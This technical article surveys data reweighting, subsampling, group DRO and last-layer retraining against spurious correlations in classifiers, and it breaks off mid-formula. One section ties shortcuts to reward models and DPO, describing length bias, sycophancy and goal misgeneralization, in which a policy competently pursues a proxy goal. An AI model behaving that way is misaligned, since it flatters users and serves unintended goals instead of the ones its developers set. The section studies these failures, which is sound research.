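# Data reweighting and counterfactual augmentation against spurious correlations

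## Shortcuts, groups and the problem these remedies address

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, using whatever in them helps predict the label. Some patterns that help in training exist only because of how the data was collected. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. It performs well on data like its training data and badly wherever the pattern breaks. One family of remedies changes the data and leaves the learning algorithm mostly unchanged. Engineers can discard examples, give some of them more weight, or add altered copies in which the misleading pattern no longer holds.

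### Waterbirds and the background reader

The standard test case is a collection of bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. The model has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, which gives these counts:

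| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, report that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues wrote when they introduced the data. The table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, swaps "land" and "water" in both its rows and its columns, so the 56 appear there as landbirds on water.

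A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, or 95.0%. It scores 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but 0% on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, so a model that classifies by background alone would get exactly half the photographs right. The published averages don't reflect this because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. With that weighting, the same model averages 95.0% without using the bird at all.

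The background here is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in training but that the designer does not want the model to use. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the correct label. A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For the background reader it is zero. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

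$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every example counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average.

ERM does better than the background reader, but the shortcut still clearly affects its results. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training photograph correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. This baseline varies a good deal with the training settings. Idrissi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, but they tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. It reached 85.5% on the worst group. Worst-group figures from different papers are therefore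 hard to compare without checking how each team tuned its models.

### Three more benchmarks

CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with blond or non-blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence tend to appear in pairs labeled as contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, with the mention of a demographic identity as the spurious feature.

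The group counts in Hill and colleagues make it possible to work out how far each spurious feature would get a model by itself on the training set:

| Benchmark | Smallest training group | Always guess the commonest label | Best guess from the spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with negation | 33.4% | 38.1% |
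| CivilComments | 12,731 toxic comments, no identity mentioned | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds is unusual among these datasets because its spurious cue nearly gives the label away. In CelebA, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both, and gender alone adds nothing to accuracy. Gender still shifts the odds, which seems to be enough to do damage when the network combines it with evidence about the hair. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM averaged 94.8% accuracy on CelebA but 41.1% on the worst group. The gap was smaller on MultiNLI, where only 7.1% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, with 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. A remedy that works on Waterbirds may not work on the many real cues that are weaker and harder to separate from other features.

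### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

The bird is clearly visible in Waterbirds images, so the failure needs explaining. Idrissi and colleagues use a small artificial problem, adapted from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In this problem, the core feature is enough to classify almost perfectly, but the trained model still neglects it.

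Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and an input with three parts,

$$x = (\gamma_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}},\;\; \gamma_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}},\;\; \gamma_{\text{noise}}\,x_{\text{noise}}).$$

The core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ scatters around the label. The spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ scatters around an attribute that agrees with the label in nine examples out of ten, a correlation of 0.8. The 1,200 noise features in $x_{\text{noise}}$ scatter around zero and carry no information about the label. All of them have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the scales $\gamma$ are 4 for the spurious feature, 1 for the core feature and 20 for the noise. The model is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total.

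The model learns faster from features with larger scales. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its input. The weight is then multiplied by that input to compute the score, so a feature's scale affects its contribution twice. If all weights start at zero, one step of size $\eta$ makes the spurious weight $\tfrac12\eta \times 4 \times 0.8 = 1.6\eta$ and the core weight $\tfrac12\eta \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5\eta$ (the ½ is the slope of the logistic loss at a score of zero). On a typical example where the spurious feature agrees with the label, it moves the score in the correct direction by $4 \times 1.6\eta = 6.4\eta$, almost thirteen times the core feature's $0.5\eta$. When the spurious feature disagrees with the label, the two contributions sum to $-5.9\eta$, so the model gets the example wrong, ignoring noise.

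As training continues, the model classifies the nine-tenths majority confidently and their loss flattens, so they stop influencing the weights. The remaining loss comes from the exceptions. A larger core weight would correct them, but so would the noise features. With more noise features than training examples, each example has a noise pattern almost unlike any other, and the model can adjust the noise weights to correct one exception while hardly affecting the rest. In effect it memorizes the exceptions, and training error falls to zero. A new exception at test time has an unfamiliar noise pattern, so the memorized corrections do not apply and the model's prediction follows the spurious feature. Idrissi and colleagues found this pattern with ERM, averaged over eight random seeds. A rule that used only the core feature would have erred about once in 10¹¹ examples.

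Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, had explained the preference differently, by how much memorizing each solution requires. In their account, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the exceptions, whereas a model that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example, in any group, where noise makes that feature misleading. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, and logistic regression trained for long enough converges to the smallest weights that fit all the data. They prove that the squared size of the weights need only grow with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, but must grow with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature alone. If a rule based only on the bird misclassified 10% of the Waterbirds training photographs, for example, the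 model would have to memorize about 480 of them, compared with 240 for a rule based only on the background.

The two accounts are compatible, and Sagawa and colleagues say that the core feature need not be noisier in real data; it might just be more complex. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study complexity in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, using a small neural network with two trained layers. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts anything by itself. A third input equals the label except in a small fraction of cases. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. After that, little loss remains on the majority examples, and the network barely learns the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly enough data to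 learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

That theorem holds only if the fraction of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger. For a fixed fraction, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. The difference matters a lot in practice because some remedies assume that the core feature is already in the trained network and only needs more weight.

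Relying on a spurious feature is also consistent with ERM's objective. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this reliance trades off against test loss, so some of it can improve performance on data from the same source. Collecting more of the same data does not remove this advantage.

### From labels to preferences and goals

Language models and game-playing agents produce something more open-ended than a class label. The word policy covers both: it is the model that chooses the actions or writes the responses. Many language-model policies learn from comparisons. A person, or another AI system, looks at two responses to one prompt and picks the better, and the result is a preference pair. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any single response a score, and those scores then train the policy. The Bradley-Terry model links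 scores to choices. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

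The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between two responses, so the toy example applies here too. If the better response in most pairs is also the longer one, length predicts the choice, and it is much easier to measure than quality. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it also uses the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace Bradley-Terry with two older models that, unlike the plain version, allow the verdict "equally good". Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, connect spurious features in DPO and similar methods to length bias and sycophancy, the habit of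 telling users what they want to hear, and warn of worse problems in future systems. In a companion post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, they worry that a company may want a model that always picks the most helpful, harmless and honest action, even in unfamiliar situations, but training may produce one that chooses by some combination of other features.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization when a policy trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguished it from plain incompetence and demonstrated it in agents trained on procedurally generated game environments. The unintended goal is often a proxy, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines as a goal that encourages much the same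 behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour after deployment. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the failure requires either such a proxy or training environments with too little variety.

The proxy plays much the same role as the background in Waterbirds, and the intended goal plays the role of the bird. Both criteria work well on nearly all the training data, and they give different answers in only a few cases, if any.

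A classifier that relies on the background only outputs a wrong label, while a policy keeps acting and competently pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans ahead using a model of how its environment responds and a biased reward model. A better model of the environment would normally improve generalization, but here it can make things worse because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

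Reward models complicate the comparison. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, a policy that pads its answers is maximizing the reward it was trained on. That is a misspecified reward, which can be hard to distinguish from goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. The same 2022 paper relays a conjecture, which it labels speculative, that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes because of goal misgeneralization, with no fault in the reward. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, so telling the two apart is even harder.

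For remedies that work on the data, the most serious difference between an image classifier and a policy is whether the training data contain exceptions to the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues knew in 2019 that the background was the problem because they had pasted it in, and 240 of their training photographs break the pattern. With a policy, perhaps nobody has thought of the proxy, and the training data may contain no case in which the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different actions. Upweighting then has no examples to act on. Sagawa and colleagues limited the claim for their own method to spurious correlations that someone has specified in advance.

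## Balancing classes and groups by discarding or reweighting data

When the training data contain exceptions to the pattern and each example has a group label, engineers can make the groups equal in number or influence. Idrissi and colleagues tested how well balancing works on its own by comparing four ways of doing it against ERM and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Group DRO is a more elaborate method that Sagawa and colleagues studied in the 2019 paper introducing Waterbirds.

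### Four ways to balance, and group DRO

Balancing can equalize either the classes or the groups, and it can do so by subsampling or by reweighting. Subsampling discards examples at random, once, before training starts, until every class or group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps every example but changes how often training draws it, so that each batch contains, on average, equal numbers from each class or group. Multiplying the loss of the rarer examples has the same effect on average. On Waterbirds the four combinations work out as follows:

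| | By subsampling | By reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,113 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds remain | All 4,795 photographs remain, and half of the draws are waterbirds |
| Groups | 56 photographs from each of the four groups remain | All 4,795 photographs remain, and a quarter of the draws come from each group |

Group subsampling leaves 224 photographs, less than 5% of the data. Group reweighting samples each photograph of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each photograph of a landbird on land.

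Balancing the groups removes the correlation, because each background then appears equally often with each kind of bird, but balancing the classes does not. Class balancing would keep a random 1,113 landbirds, about 1,057 on land and 56 on water, so the background would still give the right answer for 95% of the remaining photographs. On CelebA, class balancing makes the spurious feature more useful. Gender alone does not improve the best guess in the full training set, but once half the pictures show blond people, guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men gets 71% of them right. Class balancing needs no group labels, and it can still help on CelebA because it raises the share of blond men, the smallest group, from 0.9% to 2.9%.

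Group DRO keeps all the data and minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to 1. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, rescales all the weights, and then updates the model with each example's loss multiplied by the weight of its group. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value Idrissi and colleagues used, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22 and a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.05.

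Group reweighting sets weights in advance from group sizes, but a small group is not always a hard one. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed weighting gives the same solution as group DRO, although finding those weights requires solving an equivalent problem. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they construct a problem with two examples in which group DRO finds a model with a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

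### The comparison on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the two image benchmarks and BERT, a language model from 2018, on the two text benchmarks. They tuned every method as they had tuned ERM, trying 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and ran each combination five times. When they chose the combination and stopping point without group labels in the validation set, every method lost at least ten points on average. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test sets, in percent:

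| Method | Needs group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
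| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Both forms of group balancing gain about five points over ERM. Group DRO's average lead of 1.7 points over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly in a statistical test at the 5% level. Group subsampling is also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through its training data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

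On MultiNLI, group DRO beats the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too blunt for a spurious feature as rare as negation. Most pairs contain no negation word, so a model has to learn a lot besides negation to do well. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and group reweighting takes half of its draws from the 7.1% with negation. Group DRO can limit the extra weight on the negation groups to times when their loss is high. The 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues fit this explanation. Upweighting the small groups on MultiNLI gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. They thought the upweighting had overemphasized the rare group to the detriment of the others.

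The other exception is class subsampling on CivilComments, at 51.2%, ten points below ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random discarding may remove most or all of the worst group, but the CivilComments group counts don't support this very well. Class subsampling keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and an equal number of non-toxic ones, of which about 11,600 would mention an identity, so none of the four groups comes close to disappearing. The cause of the drop is unclear.

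Comparisons that combine results from different papers can misrepresent group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it at 91.4% on Waterbirds and group reweighting at 87.6%. The 87.6% matches the result from Idrissi and colleagues. The 91.4% matches the result from Sagawa and colleagues, who also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with a tunable constant $C$, to give small groups more emphasis in training. In a separate experiment with strong weight decay, that term alone raised group DRO from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods under one protocol, group DRO scored half a point below group reweighting on Waterbirds.

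### Why weights fade and deletions do not

The results in the table depend on regularization, which here means weight decay and early stopping. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using only models trained to the end with a weak weight decay of $10^{-4}$. Group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, ERM 9.4, group DRO 10.3 and group reweighting 12. Group subsampling and group reweighting had been within half a point of each other, but now scored 77.3% and 66.4%.

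Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed that weights lose their effect as training continues. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted one class over the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), this effect had largely gone, and changing the weights made no more difference than changing the random seed. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, while networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their seed agreed 78% of the time.

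The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Suppose a network classifies an example correctly with margin $m$, the amount by which its score favours the right class. For large $m$ the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. That shift is large while margins are around 1 or 2. But once a network fits every training example, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores, and the margins grow without limit. When they reach several hundred, a shift of 5.5 has little effect.

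For a linear classifier on data that it can separate perfectly, training converges in direction to the max-margin solution,

$$\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i),$$

which contains no weights. Only the examples nearest the boundary, which researchers call support vectors, determine where it lies. Reweighting leaves these examples in place, whereas discarding data can remove some of them and so move the boundary. Proofs of this cover only linear models, and the experiments of Byrd and Lipton suggest that something similar happens in ordinary networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a more general theoretical account.

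This also explains why some kinds of regularization help. Weight decay stops the scores from growing, so the shift of $\ln w$ continues to matter, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the scores, and it restored none of the effect. Byrd and Lipton noted that the effective strength of the weights therefore depends on the amount of weight decay, which nobody has a principled way to choose. The effect of the weights can also fade slowly. BERT needed more than 100 epochs before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights, but engineers typically fine-tune it for three or four, so a team that stops then may get most of the benefit of its weights.

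Subsampling has a second advantage, which follows from the account of memorizing in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper. On the full Waterbirds training set, a bird rule with a 10% error rate requires memorizing twice as many photographs as the background rule. Group subsampling leaves 224 photographs, of which the bird rule requires memorizing about 22 and the background rule 112, so the preference for less memorizing now favours the bird rule.

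They tested this on CelebA with a small image network, ResNet-10, of varying width. With group reweighting, the narrowest network could not fit all the training data and reached 74.4% accuracy on the worst group. Widening the network until it fit everything lowered worst-group accuracy to below 40%. With group subsampling, the trend reversed, and a wide network reached 84.9% on the worst group using only 3.4% of the images. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as the narrow network's 88.7%. They also prove that reweighting can fail in a linear version of the problem. If majority examples outnumber exceptions by at least 2,000 to 1 and the model has enough noise features to memorize the training data, it misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group whatever the weights. Without the noise features, a reweighted model can keep that error below one quarter.

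Group DRO has the same weakness, because a model with almost no loss on any training example also has almost no loss on the worst group, which leaves the method nothing to correct. In the 2019 experiments with standard regularization, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA. With much stronger weight decay, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. The stronger regularization kept the model from fitting every training example, and the training objective then determined which examples it got wrong. On Waterbirds, group DRO outperformed ERM even under standard regularization, with 76.9% against 60.0%, so the two objectives can give different results even for networks that fit all their training data.

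Idrissi and colleagues add that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because a short run never reaches many of the majority examples. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right).$$

Their best group-reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped after 3 epochs. If an epoch is 4,795 draws, it had trained on about 64% of the landbirds on land, and on each waterbird on land about 64 times. The resemblance is weaker on CelebA than they claim. They state that the best model there stopped after 3 epochs, having trained on 44% of the majority examples, but the formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three.

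Discarding data does not always protect a model. Class subsampling lost 8.5 points in the test without strong regularization, compared with 1.5 for group subsampling. This is likely because class subsampling leaves the correlation in the data, so relying on the background and memorizing the exceptions is still the easier solution.

### Which form of class balancing works

Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling because it never beat ERM by more than a fraction of a point on any benchmark. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that the method's value depends on which class contains the small group. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer image network, ConvNeXt-V2, with standard settings and no early stopping, until the models fit the training data almost perfectly.

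The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 5.7 to 1 on CelebA and 7.9 to 1 on CivilComments. On both datasets, the performance of class reweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than with no balancing, whether the method changed how often examples were sampled or how much their losses counted. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since training repeats the few blond men in CelebA until the network memorizes them. Class subsampling worked well on CelebA because the blond men belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 of them are kept while examples from the larger class are discarded. It hurt performance on Waterbirds, where landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class and subsampling cuts them from 184 to about 56.

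With only class labels, an engineer cannot check where the small groups are. LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture that discards part of the larger class and then samples from the remaining data so that each class is drawn equally often. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to twice the number of waterbirds before sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 gave 77.6%. The mixture outperformed all three plain forms of class balancing on both datasets, but on CelebA plain class subsampling remained best at 74.1%. Choosing a method by its accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

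The two image results are below the 86.1% and 82.9% that Idrissi and colleagues reported for class reweighting with an older network. The difference probably comes from tuning, because they used group labels to choose the settings and when to stop training. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. Class reweighting may therefore look safe in a benchmark study but still fail for a team that has no group labels for tuning.

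The same experiments revise the 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models do worse on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image networks of 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models of 4.4 to 109 million. With the right form of class balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fit every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong form, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues had widened one small network or added random features on top of a fixed one. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of pretrained models, which is closer to how engineers work.

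Some inequality between groups remains after the classes are balanced. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely the features that each network computes just before its last layer spread within each group, along the direction of greatest variation. Within a class, the smaller group almost always had the wider spread, and the class with the greatest imbalance in spread usually also had the largest gap in accuracy. This correlation across four datasets does not establish that the spread causes the errors.

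### Evidence from larger models

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. A short search in October 2026 found no studies that measure worst-group accuracy after class or group balancing on large language models or vision-language models, which take both images and text. Recent comparisons often use the same older networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests resampling and group DRO on ResNet-50 and BERT, and *UNMASK* (2026) tests several remedies on BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

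The *UNMASK* results suggest that the choice of pretrained model can matter about as much as the remedy. On natural-language-inference pairs, ERM scored 62.1% on the worst group with BERT and 71.3% with RoBERTa, while the best remedy raised BERT to 73.9%. But that group has only 87 test pairs, so a single pair changes the score by more than one percentage point.

Some studies of larger models address closely related questions. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) measures the worst-group accuracy of vision-language models on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it corrects their predictions without training them on balanced data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tunes such models on examples of many different spurious correlations. Raising the share of these examples resembles upweighting, except that it improved accuracy even on spurious correlations absent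 from the fine-tuning data. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varies the share of spurious examples in the training data of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one instruction-following task, raising that share from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy after DPO from 40.1% to 37.1%, averaged over three model sizes. The drop was 4.2 points for the largest model and 1.6 for the smallest. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show accuracy for the worst-performing group.

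The most direct evidence comes from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which fine-tunes six language models on data with shortcuts of different strengths and tests them on data where the shortcut is reversed. It proposes a method that edits inputs at test time and compares it with fine-tuning on shortcut-balanced data. One version of the method often performed nearly as well as balanced training, and another sometimes outperformed it.

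## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

Balancing the groups in a training set requires a group label for every example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that refitting only the network's last layer on a few hundred balanced examples can achieve much the same result.

In a network such as ResNet-50, the layers before the last turn an image into 2,048 numbers called features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If some features respond to the bird and others to the background, a network that relies on the background may already have the features needed to classify the bird but weight them badly. New weights in the last layer would then be enough to correct it.

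### Deep feature reweighting step by step

The method of Kirichenko and colleagues is called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take held-out examples, which the network has not trained on, label their groups and balance them by group subsampling.
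4. Compute the frozen features of these examples and fit a new linear classifier to them.

The last step is logistic regression with one additional term. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$ and $B$ is the balanced set, the new weights $w$ and offset $b$ solve

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w\cdot h(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop unneeded features. The strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

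The held-out examples came from the benchmarks' validation sets. The smallest validation group on Waterbirds has 133 photographs, so each balanced sample contains 532. The smallest on CelebA is 182 blond men, which gives 728 images, and the MultiNLI samples contain 3,678 sentence pairs. More examples have to be labelled than the samples contain, because finding the 182 blond men means checking the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set.

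These are the test accuracies in percent, with the averages weighted by each group's share of the training set:

| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

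DFR roughly matches group DRO with far fewer group labels. Its lead over ERM would shrink to about seven points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA if it were compared with the carefully tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues. But that tuning required many full training runs, whereas refitting a last layer takes minutes.

Worst-group accuracy fell when Kirichenko and colleagues changed either the source of the balanced data or the number of layers they retrained. When they drew the balanced set from the training data, accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% when it came from held-out data. This is probably because the network has already fitted the training exceptions, so its features for them are unlike those for new exceptions. Retraining the final block of layers on the balanced validation data lowered accuracy on CelebA to 83.0%. Retraining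 every layer from scratch gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds, because a few hundred photographs are far too few to train a ResNet-50.

### Evidence that the features contain the bird

Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether ERM had learned anything about birds by training a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each model on normal photographs and on the same birds against a plain grey background. Every model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

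| Training photographs | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the model that had seen no exceptions during training classified 94% of the worst group correctly once the background was removed. The model in the last row never saw a natural background in training, so it could not have learned the shortcut, yet it did hardly better than 73.8% on normal photographs. Some of the errors usually attributed to the shortcut may therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird.

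Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the scores one model gave to a full photograph, to the bird alone and to the background alone. The full photograph's score was close to the sum of the other two. The network seems to process bird and background almost separately and add them together at the end. Refitting the last layer should work best on networks like this.

Much of the information about birds came from ImageNet. Fitting a last layer to the features of a pretrained network that had never trained on Waterbirds already gave 88.7% accuracy on the worst group. The same method gave only 73.1% on CelebA, so ERM on the task's own data contributed more there.

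### Gains from held-out data that looked unbalanced

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested whether DFR depends on balancing the groups in its held-out set. They used class-balanced last-layer retraining, which draws each class equally often and ignores the groups. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing.

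In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random into two parts, trained a network by ERM on one, and retrained its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data. Both parts had the same severe group imbalance, and the method used no extra data or labels, even for choosing its settings. They called this a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

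In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind that finding, tried to explain it. Their first hypothesis combined two known effects. The first is neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards the class average. Since most waterbirds are on water, the average would resemble a waterbird on water, and ERM would place its boundary based on that average. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, because the network never trained on them. The second effect is that logistic regression tends to converge to the max-margin solution, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy. A last layer fitted to the uncollapsed features of held-out examples might therefore ignore the background even if the data were unbalanced.

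Hill and colleagues measured collapse with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

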